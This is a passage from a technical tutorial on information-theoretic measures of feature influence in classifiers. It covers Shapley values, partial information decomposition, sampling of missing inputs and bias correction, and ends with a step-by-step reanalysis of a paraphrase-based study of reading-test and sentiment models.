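| Dataset | SAGE | Each input alone | One input removed |
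|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.994 | 0.967 | 0.978 |
| Bike demand | 0.982 | 0.959 | 0.965 |
| Credit quality | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.262 |
| Breast cancer genes | 0.861 | 0.872 | −0.037 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.487 | 0.487 | −0.454 |

Removing one input at a time fails badly on the digits, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and removing any one of them has little effect. Scoring each input alone does almost as well as SAGE, and slightly better on the gene data, so SAGE's extra computation adds little, at least for this purpose.

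In these experiments, SAGE filled in missing inputs without regard to the known ones, which breaks the exact link to mutual information unless the inputs are independent. This choice also changes which elements can get credit. Basu gives the example of a cancer predictor that uses a person's genotype and chest pain but not whether they smoke. If the genotype also makes people more likely to smoke, smoking gets credit under a score based on association but none under a score based only on what the model uses. A causal score could also credit genotype for its indirect effects. A Shapley division of mutual information is based on association, as is mutual information.

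### Dividing the uncertainty of one prediction

The widely used SHAP method applies Shapley values to the size of a single prediction, so it can miss an element that affects only the prediction's uncertainty. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a numerical output has mean X and spread Z. SHAP gives all the credit to X, although one needs Z to judge how far to trust the prediction.

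Their method, InfoSHAP, divides the drop in entropy instead. Take the input X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1 in the running model. If we add X₁ first, the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.500 nats, then rises to 0.611 when we add X₂. If we add X₂ first, it falls to 0.673 and then to 0.611. Averaging the two orders gives X₁ a score of 0.127 and X₂ a score of −0.045, which sum to the overall drop of 0.082. X₂ has a negative score because it moves the prediction back towards 0.5. For the input 00, X₂ scores 0.098. The average score of X₂ over all four inputs is again 0.026, its share of the total influence.

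A version based on KL divergence gives slightly different scores for the same input, 0.119 and −0.037, but the same averages. Another version replaces the entropy of the averaged prediction with the average of the separate entropies. It is easier to compute because it needs only the model's ordinary outputs, but its scores add up instead to the entropy of the input's prediction minus the average entropy of all predictions. For the input 01 that is 0.611 − 0.468 = 0.143. These differences cancel out over the dataset, so this version cannot divide the total influence, but it can show which elements make one prediction unusually uncertain.

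Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, extend that last version to models with several outputs in sequence, such as hourly temperature forecasts. They define scores at three levels: for each output separately, for each output given the earlier ones, and for all outputs jointly. By the chain rule for entropy, an element's scores at the second level add up to its joint score.

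Scoring each output separately can miss an element completely, just as scoring each input separately misses both inputs of an exclusive-or. For example, an element might determine whether two yes/no outputs, each always 50/50, are identical or independent. Each output has the same entropy whatever the element's value, so the element scores zero for both. But their joint entropy is 0.693 nats when they are identical and 1.386 nats when they are independent.

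### Redundant, unique and synergistic parts

Shapley values give the duplicate and exclusive-or cases the same scores because they divide shared and combined information equally between the elements. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed keeping these kinds of information separate. Their partial information decomposition has four parts for two elements: redundancy (Red), which either element provides, the unique information of each element (Uni₁ and Uni₂), and synergy (Syn), which requires both. The parts must satisfy

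I(Y;X₁) = Red + Uni₁

I(Y;X₂) = Red + Uni₂

I(Y;X₁,X₂) = Red + Uni₁ + Uni₂ + Syn.

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives I(Y;X₁|X₂) = Uni₁ + Syn. An element influence therefore includes redundancy and leaves out synergy, and a conditional influence does the reverse.

There are three equations and four unknowns, so mutual information alone cannot determine the parts. It does determine Syn − Red, the gap between the total and the summed element influences, which is 0.012 nats in the running model. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) points out that synergy and redundancy can be present at once, so a gap of zero may mean that both are absent or that they cancel out.

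If no part can be negative, the equations also limit the redundancy. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that redundancy is at least the sum of the two element influences minus the total, and at most the smaller of the two. For duplicates, both limits are 0.693 nats, so everything is redundant. For exclusive-or, the upper limit is zero, so everything is synergy. In the running model, redundancy can be anywhere from 0 to 0.020 nats, and published definitions give values at both ends of that range.

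| Definition of redundancy | Red | Uni₁ | Uni₂ | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 0.020 | 0.173 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Zero for uncorrelated elements | 0 | 0.193 | 0.020 | 0.012 |

For each label, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two elements provide about it, then average over the labels. The rule in the bottom row comes from Goodwell and Kumar. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) include it in their review of at least 19 approaches, *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, and find no general consensus on which is best.

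A popular definition by Bertschinger and colleagues gives the same numbers as the top row, for a different reason. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains its basis in game theory, which is that someone whose element has unique information should be able to prove it by doing something that a person with only the other element can't. In the running model, X₁ matches the label 80% of the time and X₂ matches it 60% of the time. A person who knows X₁ can flip its value at random one time in three and get a signal that also matches 60% of the time. Knowing only X₂ is therefore never an advantage over knowing only X₁, so by this definition X₂ has no unique information. X₂ is still a separate coin toss, though, so someone could reasonably call all its information unique.

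The best-known test case has two independent fair elements and four labels, one for each combination. Each element carries one bit about the label, for a total of two. Williams and Beer's definition counts one bit as redundant, one as synergistic and none as unique. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that this definition does not fully capture redundancy, and many researchers agree that two independent elements copied into the label should share nothing. Liardi and colleagues explain that this objection relies on seeing the label as a pair. If we rename the four labels A, B, C and D, it is much less obvious which information belongs to which element, yet ordinary mutual information does not depend on the names.

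With three elements, these intuitions contradict each other. Let X₃ be the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂, and let the label record all three values. Each element carries one bit about the label, but the total is only two bits, so some information must overlap if no part is negative. But any two elements are independent and determine the third, so the label is a renamed copy of those two. By the rule for copies, no pair shares any information about the label. Matthias and colleagues use this case to prove that no decomposition of three or more elements can keep all its parts non-negative, stay the same under renaming and give independent copied elements zero redundancy. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, had already shown that the game-theory definition has no non-negative extension beyond two elements.

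The number of parts also grows very quickly, from 18 parts and seven equations for three elements to 7,579 parts and 31 equations for five. Decomposition is therefore realistic mainly for two elements or two groups of elements. In the running model, the definitions disagree by up to 0.020 nats, 9% of the total, and reporting the range avoids choosing one. Synergy is at least 0.012 nats throughout the range even though the classifier only adds the effects of its elements, so synergy in this sense is not evidence of an interaction inside the model.

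### Two decompositions from 2026

In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) treated an image and a question about it as the two elements. They used Bertschinger and colleagues' definition to decompose the multiple-choice predictions of 26 models on four datasets. To estimate what a model would predict from the image or the question alone, they replaced the other's internal representation with random noise.

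Redundancy and unique image information were small throughout. On a general visual reasoning test and a hallucination test that checks whether models report objects that aren't in the image, most of the variation was in synergy, and models with more synergy were more accurate (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.74). On a medical test and another hallucination test, synergy was lower, unique language information was higher, and the correlations between synergy and accuracy fell to 0.43 and 0.36. Removing the image hurt high-synergy models most, with correlations between synergy and the size of the effect ranging from 0.40 to 0.81 across the four datasets.

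The dispute over how to define redundancy probably matters little here. Xiu and colleagues also report correlations for redundancy minus synergy, which is the same under every definition. On the two datasets where synergy mattered most, these correlations were −0.76 and −0.70, about as strong as those for synergy. And if redundancy and unique image information are close to zero, synergy is nearly the conditional influence of the image given the text, and unique language information is nearly the influence of the text alone. The chain rule, with the text first, should then give similar results with less computation.

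*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses the same definition to look for repetition in written reasoning. It treats the current step as one element, all earlier steps together as the other, and the final answer as the label. A step counts as repetitive if its redundancy with the earlier steps clearly exceeds both its unique information and its synergy. On reasoning in which people had marked the redundant steps, this rule was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 51.6% for text similarity and 48.4% for a measure of information gain.

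That is a real improvement over weak baselines, but the estimates behind it are rough. The method creates up to 50 variants of each problem with different numbers, and sorts the earlier steps, the current step and the answer into ten clusters each. A joint table of those clusters has 1,000 cells, so most must be empty. Halder and colleagues also found correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between repetition and reasoning length on school arithmetic problems. But their repetition score for a whole piece of reasoning counts its repetitive steps, and longer reasoning has more steps to count, so length itself produces some of that correlation.

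### Which division answers which question

| Question | Division | Result in the running model (nats) | What the parts add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much can we learn from this element alone? | Element influence | 0.193 and 0.020 | No fixed total |
| What would we lose without this element if we kept all the others? | Conditional influence | 0.205 and 0.032 | No fixed total |
| What does each element add in a given order? | Chain rule | 0.193 and 0.032 with X₁ first; 0.205 and 0.020 with X₂ first | Total influence |
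| What is each element's share if no order is natural? | Shapley values of I(Y;X_S) | 0.199 and 0.026 | Total influence |
| How much does each element help to predict the true label? | SAGE | −0.251 and −0.048 if the true labels are random | Reduction in loss |
| Which elements make this prediction more or less certain? | InfoSHAP | 0.127 and −0.045 for input 01 | Drop in entropy for that input |
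| Do the elements repeat each other or work only together? | Partial information decomposition | Redundancy 0 to 0.020; synergy 0.012 to 0.032 | Total influence, with the unique parts |

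## Estimating predictions when some elements are unknown

The influence of an element depends on p(y|xⱼ), the best prediction of the classifier's output from the value of element j alone. The classifier needs a complete input, so we have to build this probability from its predictions on inputs with the missing elements filled in. This usually takes many more runs of the classifier than estimating the total influence does, and it introduces error if the filled-in values are unsuitable or too few.

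### Marginalization

Marginalization averages the classifier's predictions over the values that the missing elements could take:

p(y|xⱼ) = Σ p(x_rest|xⱼ) p(y|xⱼ,x_rest).

Here x_rest stands for all the other elements, and the sum runs over their possible combinations. There are usually too many combinations to list, so a program keeps element j from a real input, fills in the rest n times with sampled values, runs the classifier on each result and averages the probability of each label. It then computes the entropy of the averaged probabilities. The mean of this entropy over many inputs estimates H(Y|Xⱼ), and subtracting it from H(Y) gives the element influence. To estimate the conditional influence of element j given all the others, the program keeps the others and samples only element j.

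The probabilities have to be averaged before taking the entropy. Averaging the n separate entropies instead would estimate H(Y|X), the uncertainty that remains when every element is known.

Replacing the missing elements with a blank, a grey patch or a column's average value takes only one run of the classifier. But this gives the classifier's response to one particular input, which can be far from its average response over the missing elements' possible values. For the exclusive-or classifier, setting the missing element to 0 gives a prediction of exactly 0 or 1, whereas averaging over both of its values gives 0.5.

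Sometimes the data already contain the samples. If a loan table has a "region" column with ten values, we can run the classifier once on every applicant and average the predictions within each region. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) prove in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* that when the known quantity has only a few possible values, splitting the problem this way makes the error shrink as fast as in ordinary averaging. This approach doesn't work for a column such as income, where almost every applicant has a different value.

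### Independent and conditional sampling

The simplest way to fill in missing elements is to copy them from another input chosen at random. This method, called independent sampling, requires no extra model, only n runs of the classifier for each input. It assumes that the missing elements are unrelated to the known ones. Conditional sampling instead draws values that tend to occur with the known ones, which requires finding or modeling those relationships first.

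The two methods agree when the elements are independent but can differ when they are not. For example, a loan classifier might have two yes/no columns, home ownership and home insurance. Half of the applicants own a home, half have insurance, and the two columns match for 90% of applicants. The classifier ignores insurance and gives "approve" a probability of 0.9 for owners and 0.1 for everyone else, so the total influence is 0.368 nats.

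| | Conditional sampling | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of home ownership | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Influence of home insurance | 0.222 | 0 |
| Insurance, once ownership is known | 0 | 0 |

With conditional sampling, 90% of the insured applicants own a home, so their average approval probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For the uninsured it is 0.18. Insurance is therefore assigned 60% of the total influence, although changing it would never change a prediction. With independent sampling, half of the filled-in applicants own a home whether or not they have insurance, so the average is 0.5 in both cases and insurance is assigned no influence.

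Independent sampling can create inputs that could never occur, although it looks better here. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two identical columns and a model that outputs their difference, which is always zero on real data. Shuffling one column breaks the match and raises the model's squared error from 1 to 3, so the column seems important even though it is unrelated to the target.

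Independent sampling can also make an estimated influence negative, which is impossible for true mutual information. Suppose a classifier compares two thermometers that each read "hot" or "cold" equally often, and gives "fault" a probability of 0.9 if they disagree and 0.1 if they agree. In the data they always agree, so every prediction is 0.1 and the total influence is zero. Sampling one thermometer independently of the other makes them disagree half the time, so the average prediction becomes 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The average prediction on real data has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so each thermometer's estimated influence is 0.325 − 0.693 = −0.368 nats.

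This suggests a check that takes no extra work. If the conditional sampling is correct, the estimates of p(y|xⱼ), averaged over all inputs, must equal the classifier's average prediction on the real data. For the thermometers, the two averages are 0.5 and 0.1, so the sampling is incorrect. A bad sampler can still pass the check, as independent sampling does in the loan example, where both averages are 0.5.

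Researchers disagree about whether attribution methods should use independent or conditional sampling. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent sampling for almost every purpose because conditional sampling treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional sampling for risk management, because independent sampling tests the model on inputs unlike any in the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on whether the aim is to describe the model or the relationships in the data. In their tests, one kind worked better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also recommends choosing according to the aim.

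Giving credit to a column the model ignores can be useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, where lenders use neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. Covert and colleagues point out that independent sampling may give race a score of zero even if the model depends on postcode. Conditional sampling would reveal the association, but it would not show whether the model uses race directly.

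Mutual information is defined using the conditional probability p(y|xⱼ), so estimating an element's influence requires conditional sampling. For example, if we learn that an applicant has home insurance, we can predict the classifier's probable output. Independent sampling instead estimates influence in a population where the elements have been shuffled. This can be reasonable if the shuffled inputs make sense, but then every term, including H(Y) and H(Y|X), has to be computed from the shuffled population.

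Computing the conditional influence as well helps show whether the model itself depends on an element. In the loan example, it is zero for insurance and 0.146 nats for ownership. A zero isn't conclusive either, since duplicated elements also score zero.

### Statistical and generative models

When exact matches in the data are too rare, we can fit a model of how the elements vary together and sample from it. For a table with a handful of numerical columns, a simple statistical model may be enough. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) compares a fitted sampler with one that draws from the exact distribution, using 500 simulated rows in each repetition. With the exact sampler, confidence intervals for the five columns contained the true importance in 92% to 97% of 100 repetitions, and the fitted sampler did about equally well. The test favoured the fitted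 sampler because its model belonged to the same family of distributions as the simulated data.

More flexible generative models can handle mixtures of numbers and categories. *xplainfi* (2026), a software package for measuring feature importance, includes one built from random forests, which are collections of decision trees. In one demonstration, it draws new body masses for penguins given all their other features, including which island they live on. For text, a language model can fill a gap in a sentence, and for images, an image generator can fill missing patches. Besides n runs of the classifier, this approach requires training the generator and running it n times for every input. It also assumes that the generator has learned the distribution of the data under study. A language model trained on the whole web, for example, may fill the gap in a film review with a grammatical phrase that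 reviewers seldom use.

Drawing more values doesn't correct the errors of an inaccurate sampler. *LUCID* (2026) gives an example where the spread of one column depends on the value of another. A sampler with the correct average but the same spread everywhere gives wrong importance scores for individual inputs. With squared error, these errors cancel over the dataset, so the global score is exactly right. Entropy isn't a linear function of the spread, so there is no reason to expect the same cancellation in an influence estimate.

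A good way to test a generator is to mix its filled-in inputs with real ones and train a simple classifier to tell them apart. If this classifier does much better than chance on new examples, the samples are unrealistic. Reading a few dozen samples also helps, since a person can often spot an impossible combination easily.

### Paraphrases from a language model

Wang and colleagues estimate a classifier's prediction when a text's meaning is known but its wording is not by averaging the classifier's predictions over several paraphrases of the text. This lets them divide a passage's influence into the parts due to its meaning and its wording. Each text requires several calls to a language model, but the paraphrases can be reused for other classifiers.

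The method assumes that paraphrases keep the meaning and cover the range of wordings that people would use. If the paraphrases change the meaning, predictions vary too much within each set, which makes wording look more influential than it is and meaning look less influential. If the language model writes every paraphrase in the same style, predictions vary too little, which has the opposite effect.

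A fall in accuracy is one sign of a problem. When Wang and colleagues replaced the passages in a set of Cambridge English exams with paraphrases, their classifier's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 69.4%. The paraphrases may have lost details needed to answer the questions, or they may be unlike the classifier's training text. Wang and colleagues also removed questions that mention things such as a numbered paragraph, because a paraphrase might not preserve the numbering.

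Another check uses text embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers that should be close together when the texts have similar meanings. In RACE++, paraphrases of the same passage had an average spread of 0.016, compared with 0.101 for different passages. For a set of tweets, the figures were 0.081 and 0.149. Paraphrases of the same tweet were therefore more than half as spread out as different tweets, so I would be cautious about separating wording from meaning in texts that short.

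### Training a second model

Instead of sampling, we can train a second model to predict the classifier's output from incomplete inputs. During training, we replace random elements with a "missing" marker, and the second model learns to match the probabilities that the original classifier gives to the complete input. Under cross-entropy loss, the best possible match is exactly p(y|xⱼ). Training can take a lot of computation, but afterwards each estimate takes one run instead of n, which greatly reduces the computation needed for Shapley values.

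The method assumes that the second model learns the averages accurately for every pattern of missing elements. Two cases with known answers can test this. The second model's predictions should match the original classifier's when nothing is hidden, and the average prediction over the dataset when everything is hidden. If either differs, the predictions for partly hidden inputs are probably wrong too.

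The second model's loss on new inputs is a safer estimate of H(Y|Xⱼ) than the entropy of its predictions. The model's errors can only raise its expected loss above H(Y|Xⱼ), so the estimated element influence is, if anything, too low, and the estimated conditional influence of the other elements is too high. The entropy of the model's predictions could be either too high or too low.

Training a separate network for the case of an unknown input can lead to a large error. In *ML-PWS*, Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde (2025) simulated a system whose input and output shared about 10 nats of information. The separate-network method gave 13 nats at best, while their own method, which averaged a single network's predictions over sampled inputs, gave 9.93. The separate network was too simple to represent the averaged distribution, a problem that is less likely with a few labels than with long sequences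 of measurements.

When several trained models give different importance scores, one can average the scores, or average the models' predictions and score the result. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches and shows that for modern models the error comes mainly from excess risk, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. Averaging the scores leaves this error in place, but averaging the predictions reduces it, because with a loss such as cross-entropy the combined model's loss is no higher than the average loss of its members.

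They want to learn about the data, so they treat an imperfect model as a source of error. When the aim is to describe one deployed classifier, its mistakes are part of what we want to measure, and replacing it with an ensemble would mean describing a different classifier. But the result does apply to the second model, which only serves to estimate p(y|xⱼ), so it is better to train several of these, average their predictions, and compute the influence once.

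### Why small samples give biased results

Even with a perfect sampler, the average of n sampled predictions has too little entropy on average if n is small, although its probability for each label is unbiased. With n = 1, the average is a single sampled prediction, so the missing elements appear to add no uncertainty.

To find the size of the bias, we fix the value of element j. Let m(y) be the true average probability of label y, and v(y) the variance of the individual predictions around it.

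1. The average of n independent predictions has mean m(y) and variance v(y)/n.
2. Each label contributes −p ln p to the entropy, and the second derivative of this is −1/p. In a second-order expansion around m(y), the first-order term averages to zero, so the expected entropy of the average is about H(m) − (1/2n) Σ v(y)/m(y).
3. Setting n = 1 gives the average entropy of the individual predictions, H(m) − ½ Σ v(y)/m(y). The conditional influence of the other elements is the difference between H(m) and this, or about ½ Σ v(y)/m(y).
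4. The estimate of that influence is the entropy in step 2 minus the one in step 3, which is (1 − 1/n) × ½ Σ v(y)/m(y).

The estimated conditional influence is therefore about (1 − 1/n) of the true one. With four draws, it should be about 25% too low.

We can check this exactly for an extreme case where every prediction is certain and the two labels are equally likely. The true conditional influence is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. With four draws, all four agree with probability 2/16, giving an entropy of zero. They split three to one with probability 8/16, giving 0.562 nats, and two to two with probability 6/16, giving 0.693 nats. The expected estimate is 0.541 nats, 22% too low.

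| Draws | Expected estimate | Exact loss | Loss by the rule | After multiplying by n/(n − 1) | After the jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.347 | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.541 | 22% | 25% | 0.721 | 0.732 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 8% | 10% | 0.711 | 0.698 |

The rule is only approximate here because certain predictions are far from their average, where a second-order expansion is least accurate.

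*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) describes the same downward bias for the predictions of several neural networks on one input. It also proves that the difference in entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of predictions. On a four-label task, the conditional influence estimated from two draws per input therefore cannot exceed ln 2, although the true value could be as high as ln 4.

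### Which influence is too high

Because the estimate of H(Y|Xⱼ) is too low, the influence of element j, H(Y) − H(Y|Xⱼ), is too high, and the conditional influence of the other elements, H(Y|Xⱼ) − H(Y|X), is too low by the same amount. These errors cancel in the total, H(Y) − H(Y|X). The total has a similar bias from using a finite number of inputs, but with 500 inputs that bias is only about 0.2%.

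The error inflates the estimated influence of weak elements most, because more of the variation in the output depends on the other elements. In the previous section's model, the true influences are 0.193 nats for X₁ and 0.020 for X₂. With four draws, the expected estimates are 0.201 and 0.070. The estimate for X₂ is more than three times its true value, while the estimate for X₁ is only slightly too high, so the two influences appear much closer than they are.

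### Correcting the bias

The simplest correction multiplies the estimated conditional influence by n/(n − 1) and subtracts the increase from the element influence. For X₂ in the running model, this lowers the expected estimate from 0.070 to 0.018, close to the true 0.020. If the number of draws varies between inputs, each input needs its own correction before averaging. An input with a single draw can't be corrected, because one draw gives no information about how much the predictions vary.

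The jackknife, which Christensen and colleagues use, assumes nothing about the size of the bias except that it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. It recomputes the entropy n times, leaving out a different draw each time, and combines the results as n × (entropy with all draws) − (n − 1) × (average entropy with one left out). In the coin example, it is slightly worse than the simple correction at four draws but clearly better at ten.

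Repeating the estimate with several values of n is also worthwhile, and it takes no extra runs because random subsets of the saved predictions can provide the smaller samples. Reinhardt and colleagues plot their estimates against 1/n, fit a straight line, and extend it to 1/n = 0, which corresponds to infinitely many draws. If the points don't lie near a line, n is still too small for the method to be reliable. In the coin example, a line through the estimates at n = 4 and n = 10 gives 0.706 nats, compared with a true value of 0.693.

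Estimates that use sampled averages to score separately recorded outputs are biased upward, because the sampling error affects only the logarithm. The entropy of a sampled average is biased downward, because the error also affects the weight multiplying the logarithm.

All these corrections assume independent draws. Near-identical paraphrases make the bias larger than 1/n, and paraphrases chosen to cover different reading levels may make it smaller. If the program averages over every possible value with the right weights, there is no bias to correct.

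Corrections reduce bias but also add random error. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) doubles the random error when n = 2, and *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) describes the same trade-off for other estimates of the bias. If more runs are possible, 20 uncorrected draws are better than two corrected ones.

Rainforth and colleagues work out how to divide a fixed number of runs between inputs and draws. For smooth functions, which include entropy as long as no probability is zero, the number of inputs should grow in proportion to the square of the number of draws per input. With eight times as many runs, one would use four times as many inputs and twice as many draws for each.

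### Confidence intervals

The bootstrap estimates how much the results would vary with a different set of inputs. A program draws a new dataset of the same size from the original inputs, with replacement, so some inputs appear several times and others not at all. It then recomputes every influence and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the values for each influence form an approximate 95% confidence interval. The classifier doesn't need to run again, because the program reuses each input's saved predictions.

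Johnsen, Strümke and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data*, introduced bootstrap intervals for a simplified version of SAGE, computed on data the model had not trained on. They point out that the uncertainty reported by the original SAGE software reflects only how far its random sampling has converged, so it can fall to almost zero with enough computing time, even if the dataset has only 50 inputs.

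The program should resample related inputs as a group. If several questions share a passage, for example, it should resample whole passages, because resampling the questions separately would usually make the interval too narrow. It should not resample the draws within an input, because repeated draws lower the entropy of the average again, adding a second bias of about 1/n to the first.

A bootstrap interval doesn't account for the bias. In the running model with four draws per input, using more inputs would narrow the interval for X₂ around 0.070, and it would soon exclude the true value of 0.020. The bias correction therefore has to be part of the calculation that the bootstrap repeats.

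### Checklist

1. Decide whether the aim is to measure what an element reveals about the output, which requires conditional sampling, or how the model responds when elements vary independently.
2. Use groups of real inputs if the known element has few values. Otherwise choose a sampler or train a second model.
3. Read some of the filled-in inputs, and check that the estimates of p(y|xⱼ) average to the classifier's mean prediction on real data.
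4. Run the classifier, save every prediction, and average the probabilities before taking entropies.
5. Recompute the influences with several values of n, correct the bias, and add draws if the corrected results still change.
6. Bootstrap over inputs, or over groups of related inputs, with the correction included each time.
7. Report the sampler, the number of inputs, the number of draws, and the estimates before and after correction.

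## A published measurement, step by step

In 2024, Wang and colleagues measured what influences the answers of reading-test models, sentiment classifiers and an essay grader. They mainly wanted to help exam writers, who can make a question harder by changing either the passage or the question and may want to know which matters more. The best evidence would be how human candidates spread their answers over the options, but collecting this for many versions of every passage would cost too much, so they used language models as stand-in candidates. They cited earlier work in which the models' probabilities roughly matched the spread of human answers after a small adjustment. The models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the figures mainly serve to illustrate the method.

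### Models, tests and paraphrases

For the reading tests, Wang and colleagues mainly used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, which they trained further on RACE++ questions. They then measured it on three sets of tests, all with four options per question.

| Test set | Source | Passages | Average words per passage | Average questions per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest | Fictional stories | 142 | 209 | 4 |
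| RACE++ | English exams in China | 1,007 | 278 | 3.7 |
| CMCQRD | Cambridge English exams | 150 | 683 | 5.5 |

GPT-3.5 paraphrased each passage eight times, each time at a different reading level. The levels ranged from text for an average 11-year-old to "extremely difficult to read" text for professionals. Llama-2 answered every question about a passage once with each paraphrase, so a passage with four questions produced 32 predictions.

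The sentiment classifiers were versions of RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model. Each text they classified had seven paraphrases, because no review was difficult enough to fall in the hardest reading level.

### Separating meaning from wording

Let C be the text of a passage, S its meaning, and Q a question together with its answer options. The text determines the meaning, so the chain rule divides the total influence into three parts:

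I(Y;C,Q) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;C|S) + I(Y;Q|C).

The three terms are the influence of the passage's meaning, S, the influence its wording adds once the meaning is known, and the influence the question adds once the passage is known. The first two add up to the passage's element influence, I(Y;C). S can't be observed directly, so all paraphrases of a passage count as one meaning.

Each part is a difference between two entropies. All the entropies come from the same saved predictions and differ only in how much those predictions are averaged first. A small example with two answer options shows the steps. Its entries are the model's probabilities for the right answer, and each passage has its own two questions.

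| | First question | Second question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A, easy wording | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Passage A, hard wording | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Passage B, easy wording | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Passage B, hard wording | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

1. To get H(Y), average all eight predictions and take the entropy. The average is 0.55, with an entropy of 0.688 nats.
2. To get H(Y|S), average the four predictions for each passage, take the entropy of each average, and then average the entropies. The passage averages are 0.75 and 0.35, and the result is 0.605.
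3. To get H(Y|C), do the same for each paraphrase. The averages are those in the last column, and the result is 0.599.
4. To get H(Y|C,Q), take the entropy of each separate prediction and average all eight. The result is 0.538.

Meaning accounts for 0.688 − 0.605 = 0.083 nats, wording for 0.605 − 0.599 = 0.006, and the question for 0.599 − 0.538 = 0.061. The three add up to the total of 0.150 nats.

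A sentiment classifier has no separate question, so its total divides into only meaning and wording. For the essay grader, Wang and colleagues did the calculation separately for each topic and averaged the results, which measures the essay's influence once the topic is known.

### Results for the reading tests

These are the results for Llama-2, in nats:

| Test set | Total | Passage's meaning | Passage's wording | Question | Question's share |
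|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest | 0.212 | 0.068 | 0.028 | 0.116 | 54.7% |
| RACE++ | 0.298 | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.167 | 56.1% |
| CMCQRD | 0.290 | 0.067 | 0.012 | 0.211 | 72.7% |

The published question influence for RACE++, 0.161, is probably a typo for 0.167. With 0.161, the parts add up to only 0.292, whereas 0.167 gives the right total and matches the published share of 56.1%.

The question's share is highest on CMCQRD, the test set on which Llama-2 was least accurate. With the original passages, its accuracy was 79.9% on CMCQRD, 86.0% on RACE++ and 92.5% on MCTest. Wang and colleagues conclude that an exam writer can ask both easy and hard questions about a difficult passage, but only easy ones about a simple passage.

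Three test sets are not much evidence for a trend, especially as the first two have almost the same share, but a second experiment gives better support. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to label exam material as easy, medium or hard, used it to rank the passages, and recomputed the question's share for only the most difficult ones. The share rose, both for the three sets combined and within RACE++ alone. But it also rose when they kept only the longest passages, and in RACE++ the harder exams have longer passages, averaging 200 words for middle school, 308 for high school and 375 for college. Comparing easy and difficult passages of similar length would help to separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

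The difficulty classifier is weaker evidence for another of their claims, that the passage largely determines how hard its questions are. The classifier was right 85.1% of the time when given only the passage and 87.2% when also given the question and options. Always choosing the most common label would be right 61.6% of the time. However, the labels are the school levels of the exams, so all the questions about a passage have the same label. The passage could predict that label well even if its questions varied widely in difficulty.

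### Checks with other models, orders and questions

Two other models, RoBERTa and Longformer, gave similar shares to the question:

| Test set | Llama-2 | RoBERTa | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest | 54.7% | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| RACE++ | 56.1% | 56.3% | 58.6% |
| CMCQRD | 72.7% | 74.9% | 69.9% |

The totals vary much more. On CMCQRD, for example, the total was 0.290 nats for Llama-2 and 0.467 for Longformer. This suggests the shares are safer to compare across models than the amounts in nats. But all three models used the same questions and paraphrases, so their agreement doesn't rule out errors from the data or the estimator.

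Wang and colleagues also put the question before the passage in Llama-2's input. The question's share rose by less than one percentage point on RACE++ and CMCQRD, and by about two points on MCTest.

Replacing the human-written RACE++ questions made a larger difference. GPT-4 wrote four new questions for each passage, with instructions to vary their difficulty from low to very high. The question's share fell to 45.4%, so the passage had more than half of the total. Llama-2 answered 96.1% of the new questions correctly on the original passages, so even those meant to be very hard were mostly easy. When all the questions are easy, the model's confidence changes little from one to another, so their influence is small.

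### Results for sentiment and essays

| Texts | Average words | Total (nats) | Wording (nats) | Wording's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 226 | 0.472 | 0.028 | 6.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 133 | 0.472 | 0.027 | 5.8% |
| Amazon product reviews | 74 | 0.361 | 0.036 | 10.0% |
| SST-2 short film reviews | 20 | 0.210 | 0.039 | 18.6% |
| TweetEval tweets | 17 | 0.570 | 0.101 | 17.8% |
| Hewlett school essays | 383 | 0.399 | 0.116 | 29.1% |

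The first four rows use two labels, positive and negative. The tweets have four emotions as labels, and the essays have six grades, which a version of Llama-2 assigned.

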